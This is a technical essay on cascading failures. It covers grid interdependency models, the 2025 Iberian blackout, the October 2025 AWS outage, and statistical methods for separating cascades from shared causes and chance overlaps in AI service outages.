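In percolation models, coupling two networks makes both collapse after less damage. In a study published in 2017, Korkali and colleagues tested whether this still held once a model included power flow and what the communication network does. They took a 2,383-node model of the Polish grid and made a communication network by copying its layout and rewiring 10% of the links. They then connected a share q of the grid's nodes to their counterparts in the communication network and made 5% of nodes fail at random.

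For each setting they ran 1,000 simulations. In the percolation model, they counted how often more than half of the nodes stayed in the largest cluster. In the other three models, they also counted how often more than half of the original demand still had power. The results depended on what a connection did:

| Model | What happens between the networks | Effect of raising q |
|---|---|---|
| Percolation | Damage in either network breaks up the other | More collapses |
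| Vulnerable | Power equipment stops when its communication node fails | More collapses |
| Intermediate | Communication nodes may fail when local power does, but power equipment can run without them | Fewer collapses |
| Ideal | Communication nodes have reliable backup power | Fewer collapses |

Coupling helped because it let the grid's control centre detect and relieve overloaded lines. Once a minute in the simulation, the centre collected measurements through the communication network and ordered cuts in generation and demand. The percolation model does not include this control, so a connection between its networks can only do harm. In the intermediate model, connections sometimes spread failures too, but the benefit of control outweighed the damage. Valdez and colleagues likewise conclude in their review that coupling increases robustness if a power station can survive the loss of its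 control unit and reduces it otherwise.

Korkali and colleagues consider the vulnerable model unrealistic because substations can run without communications and most communication nodes have batteries. They also acknowledge that a real grid would behave differently from their simulations. For example, the simulated control centre always chose the best cuts available, which a human operator under pressure may not do.

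Layout still mattered. Korkali and colleagues compared five types of network under a simple contagion model and under the grid model without communications, and the networks ranked in nearly the same order of strength in both. Networks laid out as square grids were the weakest, and those with large hubs were the strongest. A map can therefore help to compare broad designs even when it is misleading about the effect of adding a connection.

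AI services have comparable connections. If a model provider can signal a router to send fewer requests, the two depend on each other for accurate signals, and a faulty signal could stop traffic unnecessarily. A dependency graph would show this link only as another way for a halt to spread. To judge whether the link helps overall, the analyst needs to know whether the router can keep working without the signal.

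Even the more detailed grid models leave out much of the physics. The flow equations used by Korkali and colleagues hold voltage at its normal level and set reactive power to zero. Reactive power moves back and forth in an alternating current without doing useful work, but it strongly affects voltage. In their supplement, they call setting it to zero "not a particularly good assumption". Hines, Cotilla-Sanchez and Blumsack used the same kind of simplified equations, so neither model could have produced the blackout that hit Spain and Portugal in 2025.

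### The Iberian blackout of April 2025

At 12:33 on 28 April 2025, mainland Spain and Portugal lost power. ENTSO-E, the association of European grid operators, set up a panel of 49 experts to investigate. Its briefing, ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report 28 April 2025 Blackout in Spain and Portugal* (2026), gives this sequence:

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:32:57 | 355 megawatts of generation disconnect in Granada |
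| 12:33:16 | 727 megawatts disconnect in Badajoz |
| 12:33:17 | 928 megawatts disconnect across five provinces |
| 12:33:19 | Spain and Portugal fall out of step with the rest of the European grid |
| 12:33:21 | All alternating-current lines from Spain to France and Morocco disconnect |

The cascade spread through rising voltage. Generators had been holding voltage down by absorbing reactive power. When some disconnected, voltage rose, and protective equipment disconnected other plants, which raised the voltage further. The loss of generation also left some lines carrying less power, and lightly loaded lines tend to raise voltage.

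Several safeguards were too weak or too slow. Many renewable plants absorbed reactive power in a fixed ratio to their output, so they did not respond when voltage rose. Spain allowed its main lines to reach 435 kilovolts, which left little margin before generators disconnected; Portugal's limit was 420. Operators also had shunt reactors, which absorb reactive power, but only about 58% of this capacity was in use at 12:32. They had to connect the rest by hand and ran out of time.

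The automatic emergency system worked, but it was designed for another kind of failure. It disconnects customers when generation falls short, as it did in Italy in 2003. *Review of the Iberian Peninsula incident investigation* (2026), by the American research institute EPRI, warns that disconnecting customers can sometimes make excessive voltage worse. A response that contains one kind of cascade can therefore worsen another.

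The companies involved disagree about who was at fault. Red Eléctrica's *The SO presents its report* (2025), from Spain's grid operator, says that some plants disconnected before voltage reached the level at which they were allowed to, and that others absorbed less reactive power than the rules required. The EPRI review, which the power companies Iberdrola and Endesa paid for, puts more weight on how the grid was run, noting that fewer plants able to control voltage were scheduled for that day than for any other in 2025. ENTSO-E's panel did not assign legal responsibility. It found that some generators had not met requirements and that many protection settings were wrong or unsuitable, but it also criticised the rules for controlling voltage and concluded that no single cause explained the blackout.

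The plants in Granada and Badajoz affected each other through the voltage of the grid they shared. A dependency graph would have had no arrow between them, because the Granada plants did not supply those in Badajoz. AI services can affect each other similarly through a shared pool of servers or a shared request limit. Protective software such as circuit breakers can also spread halts.

Records of earlier cascades would not have helped much either. According to ENTSO-E's *28 April 2025 Blackout*, this was the first blackout in continental Europe in which generators disconnected in a cascade as voltage rose, so an influence graph built from earlier blackouts would have missed it. But EPRI reports that Spanish voltages had repeatedly exceeded their limits and that equipment had often disconnected as a result. Operators who want early warning should therefore record near misses as well as cascades.

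The blackout also shows how a grouping rule can hide a cascade. All the events in the table happened within 24 seconds, but Dobson and colleagues' rule starts a new generation only after a gap of more than a minute. It would therefore put them all in the first generation. The analyst would count no caused outages, and this incident would lower the estimate of λ.

### Applying these methods to AI services

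Estimating λ requires only a list of halts with accurate start times, which an operator of AI services can collect. But the gaps between generations should be much shorter than a minute, because a router can switch models within seconds. It is best to calculate λ with several different gaps and repeat the calculation with random start times, as Dobson and colleagues did. If the random times give almost the same λ, the record contains little evidence of cascades.

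Different kinds of component need different rates. *Estimating the Propagation of Interdependent Cascading Outages with Multi-Type Branching Processes* (2014) extends the method to several types of outage, such as failed lines and lost demand. Suppose each model halt causes two application halts on average, and each application halt causes 0.1 model halts, perhaps through retries. An incident that starts with a model then averages 3.75 halts in total, while one that starts with an application averages 1.375. For the same system, an analyst would estimate λ at 0.27 if every recorded incident started with an application, but at 0.73 if every incident started with a model. Someone planning to isolate a model should therefore not rely on a rate that comes mostly from application failures.

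The small number of incidents is a serious obstacle. Under the Poisson assumption, the standard error of λ is roughly the square root of λ/N, where N is the number of halts in the record. This is about 0.005 for the utility's 10,942 outages, but 0.25 for the eight halts in the invented example, which is half the estimate. Removing the first incident would lower the estimate from 0.5 to 0.25. An operator would need around 200 halts to estimate a λ of 0.5 to within about 0.1. Estimating an influence graph takes far more halts, because each arrow has a separate probability.

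AI services also change too quickly for an operator to collect incidents over many years. Zhou and colleagues treat the grid as unchanged for 14 years, which is only an approximation even for power lines. When Anthropic retired Claude Sonnet 4.5, any arrows to or from that model became useless for prediction. Including older incidents gives the analyst more data, but a larger share of it describes suppliers and fallbacks that no longer exist. Engineers try to fix whatever caused the last cascade, so the recorded sequences may be less likely to happen again.

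AI services also have no agreed equivalent of the physical laws that determine where power flows. Those laws are the same in Poland and Spain, whereas traffic from a halted model goes wherever each customer's settings send it, and customers can change those settings in minutes. Even when the physics is known, a simulation can be inaccurate. When Dobson and colleagues compared their records with a grid simulation called OPA, the simulation matched the frequency of long-distance steps but produced too few outages close to the previous one. They suspect that it represented protective equipment poorly.

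An operator has one advantage over a grid engineer because people wrote the rules for routing, retries and timeouts, and the operator can look them up. Instead of waiting years for enough real incidents, the operator can simulate halts with the current settings to build an influence graph. Zhou and colleagues note that their method can use simulated cascades, real ones or a mixture. The few real incidents are then most useful for testing the simulation, especially if the analyst doesn't use them to build it.

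## Checking a dependency graph against the AWS outage of October 2025

A recorded cascade can test a dependency graph if someone has published when each service stopped and why. AWS did this for its outage of October 2025, which was the most disruptive of that year, with more than 17 million user reports, according to TechRadar's *Downtime caused historic issues in 2025* (2025). An analyst can draw the dependencies from AWS's account, work out which services should have stopped, and compare them with those that did. The database at the start of the cascade was reachable again in under three hours, but the event lasted fourteen and a half. A simple graph predicts almost none of the disruption after the database was repaired, a period that made up about 80% of the event.

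### How two programs emptied an address record

DynamoDB is a database that AWS rents to customers and uses for many of its own services. To reach it, a program first looks up its network address in the domain name system (DNS). The outage began with DynamoDB's DNS entry for US-EAST-1, the AWS region in Northern Virginia. SiliconANGLE (2025) notes that this region has six availability zones, groups of data centres with separate power, twice as many as most AWS regions.

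AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* explains how the entry became empty. A program called the Planner regularly writes plans, which list the machines that should receive traffic and how much each should get. Three copies of another program, the Enactor, run in different zones and apply the plans independently. On the night of 19 October they got in each other's way:

1. One Enactor checked that its plan was newer than the one in force and began to apply it, but had to retry several updates and fell far behind.
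2. The Planner kept writing plans. A second Enactor quickly applied one of the newest, then started a clean-up that deletes much older plans.
3. The slow Enactor reached DynamoDB's main address and overwrote the new plan with its old one. It had checked the plan's age only at the start, and by now the result was out of date.
4. The clean-up deleted the old plan, which was now in force, and all the addresses disappeared with it.

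The deletion prevented every Enactor from applying another plan, so engineers had to correct the system's state by hand. The Pragmatic Engineer's *What caused the large AWS outage?* points out that AWS has not explained why the first Enactor slowed down or said whether one had ever fallen so far behind before.

All three Enactors wrote to the same record, and the fault came from an interaction between two of them, so the third did not help. A dependency graph would still show them as three suppliers, any one of which is enough.

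### The dependencies and what they predict

AWS's account names or implies these dependencies:

| Supplier | What needs it |
|---|---|
| Address record | DynamoDB |
| DynamoDB | Server manager, Lambda, STS, Redshift, Connect, console sign-in |
| Server manager | New servers |
| Network Manager | New servers |
| New servers | Load balancers, Lambda, Redshift |
| Load balancers | Lambda, STS, Connect |
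| Lambda | Connect |

The servers here are virtual, and customers rent them through a service called EC2. The server manager tracks the physical machines that host them, and Network Manager sends each new server its network settings. Load balancers spread requests across servers. Lambda runs customers' programs on demand, STS issues temporary credentials, Redshift analyses large datasets, and Connect runs call centres.

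The simplest rule is that everything downstream of DynamoDB halts and recovers when the database does. AWS dates the database failure from 23:48 Pacific time on 19 October to 02:40 the next morning. The rule therefore predicts 172 minutes of downtime for every component in the right-hand column. If the analyst draws EC2 as a single node, the prediction also covers every server already running in the region, and therefore most of the customers' applications.

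When an analyst draws the graph from an account of the outage, its agreement with the outage is weaker evidence than a correct forecast would be. Some of these dependencies were public knowledge before October 2025, though. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption and Related Impacts*, about an outage in September 2015, described the effects on other AWS services that depend on the database.

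### Fourteen and a half hours

| Pacific time | Hours since start | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 23:48 | 0:00 | New connections to DynamoDB fail |
| 00:38 | 0:50 | Engineers trace the failure to the address record |
| 01:15 | 1:27 | Temporary fixes reconnect some internal services |
| 02:25 | 2:37 | Engineers restore the record, and customers reconnect by 02:40 |
| 04:14 | 4:26 | Engineers limit the server manager's incoming work and begin restarting parts of it |
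| 05:28 | 5:40 | New servers start to launch again |
| 05:30 | 5:42 | Some load balancers begin to produce connection errors |
| 09:36 | 9:48 | Engineers stop the automatic removal of load-balancer capacity |
| 10:36 | 10:48 | Network settings reach new servers on time again |
| 13:50 | 14:02 | Server launches recover fully |
| 14:20 | 14:32 | Container services recover, and the event ends |

The server manager holds a lease on each physical machine and uses DynamoDB to confirm it every few minutes. When DynamoDB failed, the leases slowly began to expire. A machine without a lease kept its existing servers running but could not accept new ones. At 02:25 the manager began to renew the leases across the region. There were so many that attempts timed out and went back into the queue, and the manager stopped making progress. This resembles a metastable failure, in which overload outlasts its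 cause. AWS had no established procedure for it, and engineers tried several remedies before restarts cleared the queues.

Network Manager then fell behind, with a backlog of settings to send, so new servers launched without working connections. The load balancers tested some of these servers too early and failed them, then passed them at the next attempt, so they kept removing healthy servers and adding them back. This extra work slowed the health-check system, which triggered a safeguard that moves traffic away from a whole zone and left some applications with too little capacity.

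Customers' records also show this second wave. UNC Chapel Hill's *Major AWS Outage (US-East)* (2025) declared the university's incident over at 04:39 Pacific time, 51 minutes before the load-balancer errors began. Boston University's *RESOLVED* (2025) gives 07:28 as the time staff discovered that university's incident, almost five hours after the database recovered.

### Comparing the prediction with the record

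The comparison has five steps, which an operator could also apply to an AI service:

1. Fix the graph and the prediction, using information from before the outage wherever possible.
2. Decide what counts as a halt and put all the records on one clock.
3. List each component's predicted and observed downtime, and count the minutes that appear in both.
4. Exclude halts with a separate cause and set aside those with no known cause.
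5. For each mismatch, look for the missing arrow, label or mechanism.

The length of a halt depends heavily on how a halt is defined. New server launches were down for 5 hours 40 minutes if the halt ended with the first successes, 10 hours 48 minutes if it ended when launches were operating normally, and 14 hours 2 minutes if it ended with full recovery. The table below uses the longest period and counts any period of raised errors as a halt. It covers five components that illustrate different kinds of error, so the totals are not an estimate for AWS as a whole.

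| Component | Predicted minutes | Observed minutes | Minutes in both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Servers already running | 172 | 0 | 0 |
| Launches of new servers | 172 | 842 | 172 |
| Load balancers | 172 | 519 | 0 |
| STS | 172 | 176 | 88 |
| Support site | 172 | 172 | 172 |
| Total | 860 | 1,709 | 432 |

Half of the predicted minutes matched observed ones (432 of 860), and the prediction covered a quarter of the observed minutes (432 of 1,709). For the load balancers, none of the predicted minutes matched, because their trouble began almost three hours after the database was back. An analyst who checked only which components were affected at some point would still count them as a success.

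STS shows why counting minutes is useful. Its total downtime was about as long as predicted, but it was split into two outages of 88 minutes each. The first ended at 01:19, soon after the temporary fixes reconnected internal services. Load balancer problems caused the second. A model in which each service halts once and then recovers cannot reproduce two outages of the same service.

The graph's prediction for the support site matched the outage perfectly, but partly for the wrong reason. The site's fallback in another region worked, but users could not get in because a separate system was returning wrong answers. An analyst who had included the fallback in the graph would have predicted no downtime, so the more detailed graph would have scored worse.

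Start times also don't reliably show what caused what. AWS reports that the container services' trouble began at 23:45 and Redshift's at 23:47, before the database failed at 23:48. Presumably AWS rounded these times or measured them differently. The rule that Dobson and colleagues used for power lines starts a new generation after a gap of more than a minute. Under that rule, the container services would appear to have started the cascade.

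Outside measurements have similar problems. *AWS Outage Analysis* (2025), by the network-monitoring company ThousandEyes, first dated the trouble from about 00:55 and reported that it appeared to clear by 02:35. The later version found lost data packets from 23:49 and described a recovery lasting many hours. Anyone who used only the first version would have recorded a 100-minute outage.

### Which AI services belong in the cascade

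Perplexity, an AI search company, had two outages that day and attributed both to AWS. Pingoru's *Perplexity incident* (2025), a copy of the company's status log, shows the first from 23:54 to 02:55 Pacific time, which closely matches the database failure. The second began at 08:53, more than six hours after customers could reach the database again. Another Pingoru log shows error rates back to normal by 10:34, though Perplexity did not close the incident until 14:10. The second outage overlapped with the load-balancer errors, but Perplexity didn't say which AWS service was involved. A single arrow from DynamoDB to Perplexity would explain only the first outage.

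DataRobot (2025), which runs an AI platform, also attributed its outage to AWS. It reported that the platform was recovering at 03:03, and closed the incident at 15:11.

Claude's website went down from 11:04 to 11:12, during the AWS event. *Claude.ai is unavailable* (2025) attributes the outage to a faulty update of Anthropic's own edge proxy, software that handles incoming traffic, so timing alone would wrongly place it in the cascade. OpenAI's *Single Sign On (SSO) login issues* (2025) describes about an hour and a half of login trouble on the same day without naming a cause, so that case remains unexplained unless OpenAI says more. Lists compiled from users' complaints, such as Downdetector's, can't establish the cause of an outage. Sayer reports that Downdetector called outages at Zoom, Lyft and several other companies only "possibly related" to AWS.

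### Running, starting and recovering

The prediction's largest false alarm was that servers already running would fail. They stayed healthy throughout the outage because they needed the server manager only to start, stop or change. AWS had already described this distinction in its guidance (2022), which separates a service's control plane, which creates and changes resources, from its data plane, which does the everyday work.

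A graph should therefore have separate arrows for what a service needs to keep running and what it needs to start. In the example above, load balancers need new servers to add capacity, so their predicted downtime during the database failure also falls to zero. The total predicted downtime drops from 860 to 516 minutes, and the share that came true rises from 50% to 84%. The prediction still covers only a quarter of the observed downtime, because separating the arrows removes false alarms but doesn't explain why the outage lasted so long.

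The same split matters to customers. MongoDB's *Delayed Cluster Operations and Degraded Performance following AWS Outage* (2025) lists delays in managing groups of database servers, with full recovery at 13:30. An AI service that runs on a fixed set of servers might have been barely affected that morning, while one that adds servers as demand rises could have run short of capacity.

A dependency that normally matters only when a service starts can become one the service needs to keep running. Redshift's servers use credentials that expire. When some servers could not refresh theirs, automatic software tried to replace them, but new servers could not launch. The affected clusters were stuck partway through the replacement and could not answer queries. AWS restored the last of them at 04:05 on 21 October, more than 28 hours after the outage began and well after its official end. The graph's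 arrow from new servers to Redshift therefore needs an expiry time as well as a label.

Recovery dependencies are harder to find, because a service may use them only after it has halted. Rugina, Kanoun and Kaâniche (2007), in *An architecture-based dependability modeling framework using AADL*, treat them as a separate type and warn that they are not always visible in a system's architecture. In their example, three programs pass results along a chain, and the third can restart only when the first two are free of errors. They represent this by giving the third program two failed states, one in which it may restart and one in which it may not, and by adding a component that gives permission to restart.

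Earlier AWS outages suggest that such dependencies are common. In *AID*, Yang, Shen and colleagues (2021) examined 13 major AWS outages from 2011 to 2020 and judged that five were related to dependencies between services. Two of the five involved cascades, two involved slow recovery, and one involved both. After power failures in 2012 and 2014, AWS's relational database and load-balancing services restarted quickly but could not recover fully until the storage service they both relied on was back. In 2020, AWS could not notify customers in the usual way because the notification service depended on another service that had failed.

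Yang and colleagues argue that yes-or-no arrows in a dependency graph are too coarse, and propose a score for how closely a service's request counts, response times and error rates follow its supplier's. This would help rank the dependencies that services have while running. But one score per pair cannot show that a service needs its supplier only to start, and ordinary traffic may not include a recovery.

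Engineers who know the recovery arrows can work out a restart order. *Rebooting Microreboot* (2026) does this from request traces. It treats services that depend on one another in a loop as a single group, restarts suppliers before their users, and first moves traffic away from services with many users. Huawei's cloud business marks strong dependencies and restores them first. *Managing Service Dependency for Cloud Reliability* (2022) reports that the company's dependency management system cut recovery time by more than 60%, though the figure comes from the company's own incident records rather than a controlled comparison. In October 2025, AWS restored the database before the server manager, which was the right order, but the manager still collapsed under its backlog.

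### A call between regions

Between 23:47 and 01:20, Redshift customers in every AWS region could not run queries with credentials from IAM, AWS's system for identities and permissions. According to AWS's documentation, all its commercial regions share one IAM control plane in Northern Virginia, which sends copies of the permissions to every region so that local checks can continue if the control plane fails. But because of a defect, Redshift called Northern Virginia to look up a user's groups. Customers who used Redshift's local accounts did not have this problem.

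A graph based on the design documents would have shown that a service needed Northern Virginia only when someone changed a permission. In practice, an extra call to Northern Virginia happened during ordinary queries, so the right label for this arrow was "running". Request traces from another region would probably have revealed that call.

AWS's *Appendix A*, part of the 2022 guidance, predicts that existing users can still prove their identity when the IAM control plane fails. In October 2025, many customers could not sign in to the management console until 01:25. The guidance covers a failure of the control plane alone, and AWS blames the sign-in failures on DynamoDB, so the outage does not quite refute the guidance, though anyone who had used it to forecast that night's effects would have been wrong.

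### Backlogs

To predict the long tail of an outage, an analyst needs to know how much work piles up while a supplier is down. Suppose a service normally uses a share u of its capacity, its supplier is down for a time T, and all the work that arrives meanwhile waits in a queue. Afterwards the service has only its spare capacity for clearing the queue, so this takes:

T × u / (1 − u)

A service at 50% of capacity needs one hour to clear an hour's backlog. At 80% it needs four hours, and at 90% nine.

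AWS's account has enough detail to estimate how much of its capacity one system normally uses. The system that collects messages from queues for Lambda failed and did not restart by itself. Engineers restored it at 04:40, 289 minutes after Lambda's problems began, and it had cleared the backlog by 06:00, 80 minutes later. If collection stopped completely and messages arrived at a steady rate, the system normally runs at 80/(289 + 80), or about 22%, of its capacity.

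The formula failed for the server manager because it assumes that all work reduces the backlog, but the manager's attempts to renew leases kept timing out. The length of the original failure probably mattered too, because leases expired gradually and a shorter failure would have left fewer to renew. An analyst should therefore record each queue's normal load, its capacity, how long its tasks remain valid, and whether anyone has tested a restart with the queue full. AWS is adding tests of the server manager's recovery and will limit how much work enters the systems that distribute network settings, based on how much is already waiting.

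### Safeguards and wrong answers

Several safeguards made the outage worse by acting on bad information. The health checks were supposed to remove broken servers, but they removed working ones. From 07:04, failed checks also shut down servers that Lambda needed. AWS's *Choosing the right health check with Elastic Load Balancing* describes how customers can set up a similar response, in which the cloud automatically replaces any server that fails a load balancer's check. This works well when replacements are available, but that morning they often weren't. Lambda lost capacity it could not get back, so engineers held back less urgent work to protect requests from users who were waiting for an answer.

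The connection errors stopped after engineers turned off the automatic removal of load-balancer capacity at 09:36, even though network settings were still slow to arrive. A graph that contains only suppliers and users cannot represent this fix. Each safeguard needs its own node, with an arrow from whatever it measures and another to whatever it can shut down. It also needs a limit on how much it can remove at once, which AWS is adding for load balancers.

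The support site needs a different addition. Its designers had planned for it to carry on without the system that holds customer account data if a request to that system failed. During the outage, the system instead returned invalid data, which caused the site to block legitimate users. A supplier in the graph therefore needs at least three states (working, halted and giving wrong answers), and each arrow should show what the dependent service does in the last two. The distinction matters especially for AI services, because a router that switches models after an error message won't switch when a model returns a fluent but wrong answer.

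An analyst could make a graph reproduce any single outage after the fact by adding enough labels, so the extended graph needs testing on other outages. AWS lists 18 public accounts of major events since 2011, including this one. An analyst could draw a graph from documents that existed before one of the other 17, record the prediction, and only then read what happened. The list is biased because AWS promises such accounts only for failures with broad and significant effects. An analyst could use it to find where a graph underestimates large cascades, but to count false alarms fairly, they would also have to include the many small failures that stopped nothing else.

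## Telling cascades from shared causes in AI outages

Most outages at AI companies are documented in far less detail than AWS's October 2025 outage, often with just a list of services, start and end times, and a sentence about the cause. The analyst has to decide which halts caused others and which had a shared cause. The estimate of the propagation rate λ depends on that decision, as does any plan to switch a service off. For example, a faulty update that stopped four services together gives no reason to expect that switching off one of them would stop the other three.

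### What status pages and users report

Providers post incidents on public status pages and update them from investigation to resolution. Sometimes they add a postmortem, a written explanation of what went wrong. In *An Empirical Characterization of Outages and Incidents in Public Services*, Chu, Talluri and colleagues (2025) collected everything that OpenAI, Anthropic and the chatbot company Character.AI had posted up to the end of August 2024. Of the 537 incident reports they analysed, 33 (about 6%) had a postmortem, and only two of those were Anthropic's.

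Start times on status pages can be late. On 10 April 2024, complaints about ChatGPT began to climb at about 17:30, but OpenAI did not post that it was investigating until 17:56. An error that large can reverse the apparent order of two halts.

Status pages list the services that each incident affected. Chu and colleagues report that 72% of Anthropic's incidents affected all three of its services (the developer interface, the Claude chatbot and the developer console), while only 8% of OpenAI's affected all four of its services. These figures seem to count an incident once for every service it affected, because the Anthropic counts add up to 234 although the company had posted only 141 reports. Counting each incident once gives 54% for Anthropic and 3% for OpenAI, still a large difference. Chu and colleagues attribute it to weaker isolation between Anthropic's services. That may be right, but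 the list of affected services would look the same whether one fault stopped all three or the developer interface failed and caused the other two to fail.

Software can now read such reports in bulk, but this is of limited help if the reports don't state a root cause. In *Leveraging LLMs for Structured Information Extraction and Analysis from Cloud Incident Reports*, Chu, Ilager and colleagues (2026) gathered 3,087 reports from Amazon, Microsoft and Google's clouds. Language models extracted the start time correctly in between 85% and 96% of the Amazon reports in the test sample. But the researchers extracted root causes only from Microsoft's 127 reports, presumably because the other two companies seldom stated them.

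User complaints are more plentiful but even less useful for identifying causes. The network-testing company Ookla, which owns Downdetector, counts a "high-signal disruption day" when complaints about a service exceed ten times its daily median. According to ComSoc Technology Blog's *Ookla* (2026), four large AI products had a combined six such days in the first quarter of 2025 and 51 in the first quarter of 2026. Claude had 39 of the 51 and ChatGPT had two. This difference may partly reflect user growth rather than reliability. If Ookla took the median over its whole 16-month dataset, a product that gained users quickly would pass the threshold more easily in later months.

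Measurements from outside the provider can independently time a halt, but they can't show why a server returned an error. ThousandEyes' *Anthropic Outage Analysis* (2026), for example, dates the start of a fault in the Claude developer interface to about 14:20 UTC on 23 June 2026 and describes server errors and timeouts around the world.

### Two studies of Microsoft's own records

Engineers inside a company have much better evidence. In *An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services*, Chen, Yan and colleagues (2025) compared hundreds of thousands of AI incidents from Microsoft's internal database, dated June 2020 to February 2024, with incidents in the company's other cloud services. They classified a smaller set of severe incidents by cause, by hand. Infrastructure faults caused 27.2% of these, configuration 24.5%, code bugs 21.5%, customers' incorrect use 14.1%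 and operators' errors 12.7%. Company policy prevented them from publishing the number of incidents behind these percentages.

People rather than automatic monitors reported 38.3% of the AI incidents and 13.7% of the others. When a person has to notice an incident, its recorded start time is probably later. The AI incidents also took about 1.7 times as long to bring under control.

Chen and colleagues reproduce a monitoring alert that shows how easily a shared cause can look like a cascade. The alert lists 52 failed calls to another service, 13 timeouts, 11 errors in reaching ChatGPT and six failed authentications. The cause was an application's expired secret keys, which produced the six failed authentications. An analyst who went by the most frequent error would have blamed the other service and wrongly counted a halt as having spread from it.

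*Enhancing reliability in AI inference services* (Ranganathan, Zhang and Wu, 2025) studied all 156 high-severity incidents from April to June 2025 on a Microsoft platform that runs AI models. It attributed about 60% to the inference engine (the software that runs the model), 20% to infrastructure, 16% to model configuration and 4% to operations. Monitors caught 74% of the incidents before customers reported them.

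In 150 of the 156 incidents, only one endpoint (an address where customers reach a model) failed. Ranganathan and colleagues see this as effective containment. If each of the other six incidents involved two endpoints, one of which halted the other, λ between endpoints would be 6/162, or about 0.04. The figure for the platform's customers could be far higher, because the study doesn't count the applications that stopped when an endpoint did.

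A more basic problem is that both studies assign each incident a single cause, so neither can supply a λ. Chen and colleagues chose the most prominent category, and Ranganathan and colleagues chose whichever cause came first in the incident summary. If a bad server slows an engine until requests time out, the whole chain is recorded as one incident with one label. Timeouts are the largest group within the inference-engine category, and a timeout can be the effect of a halt elsewhere.

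### The overlapping outages of 3 September 2026

Claude, Grok and ChatGPT were all in trouble for part of the same Thursday morning. The times below are Pacific and come from the companies' status pages and statements, as news outlets reported them:

| Service | Start | End | Company's explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | 06:23 | 09:16 | "Infrastructure issue" |
| Grok | 06:30 | About 10:07 | Outage at the Memphis compute centre |
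| ChatGPT and Codex, first period | 07:43 | 08:17 | Routing error |
| ChatGPT and Codex, second period | Not clear | 09:15 or 09:55 | None |

eWeek calculated that all three were affected for 93 minutes, which is the time from ChatGPT's first errors to Claude's recovery. That treats OpenAI's two periods as one. If only the routing error counts, the overlap was 34 minutes. Walker (2026), in *Widespread AI outage underway*, reported at 08:36 that Downdetector showed all three services down, 19 minutes after OpenAI had fixed the routing error. Either the second period had begun by then or users' complaints were lagging behind the recovery.

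The strongest reason to suspect a link between Claude and Grok is Anthropic's contract to rent data-centre capacity from SpaceX. SpaceXAI, which runs Grok, apologised for the Memphis outage to its users and its "impacted compute partners", but did not name the partners or explain what had failed, according to Engadget's *SpaceXAI apologizes for outage that affected Grok and other 'compute partners'* (2026). Anthropic is an obvious candidate because in May it agreed to rent all the capacity of Colossus 1, one of SpaceX's data centres in Memphis, according to ITPro's *Outages at OpenAI, Anthropic, and xAI should be a wake-up call*. The price of Anthropic's access to Colossus and Colossus II is $1.25 billion a month, according to a SpaceX filing quoted by Willison (2026).

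The timing fits reasonably well with a failure at Memphis stopping both Claude and Grok. Claude's trouble began seven minutes before Grok's, but the start times could easily be wrong by that much. Claude also recovered 51 minutes earlier, perhaps because Anthropic moved work from Memphis to capacity it rents from Amazon, Google and Microsoft instead of waiting for repairs. CircleID's *ChatGPT, Claude and Grok Suffer Overlapping Service Outages* reports that Anthropic identified the cause and deployed a fix but named no outside supplier. Memphis is the most plausible explanation for Claude's outage, but nobody has confirmed it.

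ChatGPT's errors began 80 minutes after Claude's, and ITPro notes that some users suspected load shift, with people who had lost Claude and Grok switching to ChatGPT. Load shift explains ChatGPT's first period of errors poorly, because OpenAI fixed the problem in 34 minutes while both rivals were still down, and an overload from their users should have lasted until they came back. It might explain the second period, for which OpenAI gave no cause. ChatGPT's request volume between 06:23 and 07:43 would do much to settle the question, but OpenAI has not published it.

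A fault in a supplier shared by all three AI services looks unlikely. Amazon, Microsoft and Google reported no cloud outage that morning, and Cloudflare, which carries much of the web's traffic, told ITPro that its services were working normally. CircleID points out that the three AI services could still share a supplier that has no public status page.

Some accounts add a fourth outage, at Google's Gemini. Users complained of problems, but Google did not confirm an outage, and its cloud status history shows no Gemini event that day. OECD's *Simultaneous Outages Hit Major AI Chatbots Globally* (2026), a public incident database entry with an AI-generated summary, still includes Gemini among the disruptions "confirmed by the companies". A cascade record built from that entry would include a halt that may not have happened.

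### How often outages overlap by chance

Before looking for a link between outages, an analyst should work out how often unrelated ones would coincide. Suppose provider 1 has r₁ incidents an hour, each lasting d₁ hours on average. It is then down for a share r₁d₁ of the time. A triple overlap begins when one provider goes down while the other two are already down. If provider 3 is the last to fail, this happens at a rate of r₃ × r₁d₁ × r₂d₂. Adding the cases in which provider 1 or provider 2 fails last gives the total rate:

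r₁r₂r₃(d₁d₂ + d₁d₃ + d₂d₃)

The formula assumes that incidents are independent, evenly spread over time and rare enough that each provider is usually working.

Suppose each of three providers has 20 two-hour incidents in a 90-day quarter of 2,160 hours. Each provider's rate is 20/2,160 incidents per hour, and the expected number of triple overlaps in the quarter is 0.02. If all the incidents fall in the same busiest third of hours, each rate triples within those hours. The product of the three rates rises 27-fold while the time available falls to a third, so the expected number of triple overlaps rises ninefold to 0.19.

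Data from Chu and colleagues can replace these invented counts with real ones, but they cover an earlier period and include Character.AI instead of Grok. The counts can use either every incident that the companies posted or only the minutes that the status pages marked as a partial or major outage.

| Inputs | Overlaps per quarter, spread evenly | Overlaps per quarter, all in the busiest third |
|---|---|---|
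| Illustration: 20 two-hour incidents each | 0.02 | 0.19 |
| All posted incidents to August 2024 | 0.04 | 0.32 |
| Marked outages only, to August 2024 | 0.001 | 0.009 |

The expected rate of triple overlaps therefore ranges from more than one a year to less than one a century, depending on what counts as an incident and how tightly incidents cluster. Posted incidents overlap far more often than marked outages because they are more frequent and last longer. ChatGPT's posted incidents took 3.6 hours to resolve on average, while its marked outages averaged 74 minutes. Many of the longest posted incidents were probably minor, and nobody would have noticed if three of those had overlapped.

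The busiest-third column overstates how much incidents cluster by time of day. They peak between 08:00 and 16:00 Pacific time, but some happen at night. The column also leaves out that OpenAI and Anthropic have more incidents on weekdays, which makes chance overlaps even more frequent.

Uptime Institute (2026) gives the availability of Claude's developer interface as about 99.05% over the 90 days to late April, or roughly 20 hours of downtime. That is half the downtime assumed in the illustration. If all three providers had lost 20 hours in ten two-hour incidents, the expected number of three-way overlaps would be 0.003, or 0.02 if all the incidents fell in the busiest third.

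By most of these figures, three unrelated outages on 3 September would have been a rare coincidence. But the figures need correcting for hindsight, because people would have been just as struck by an overlap between any three of the five largest providers. Five providers make ten possible trios, so the expected number of overlaps is ten times as high.

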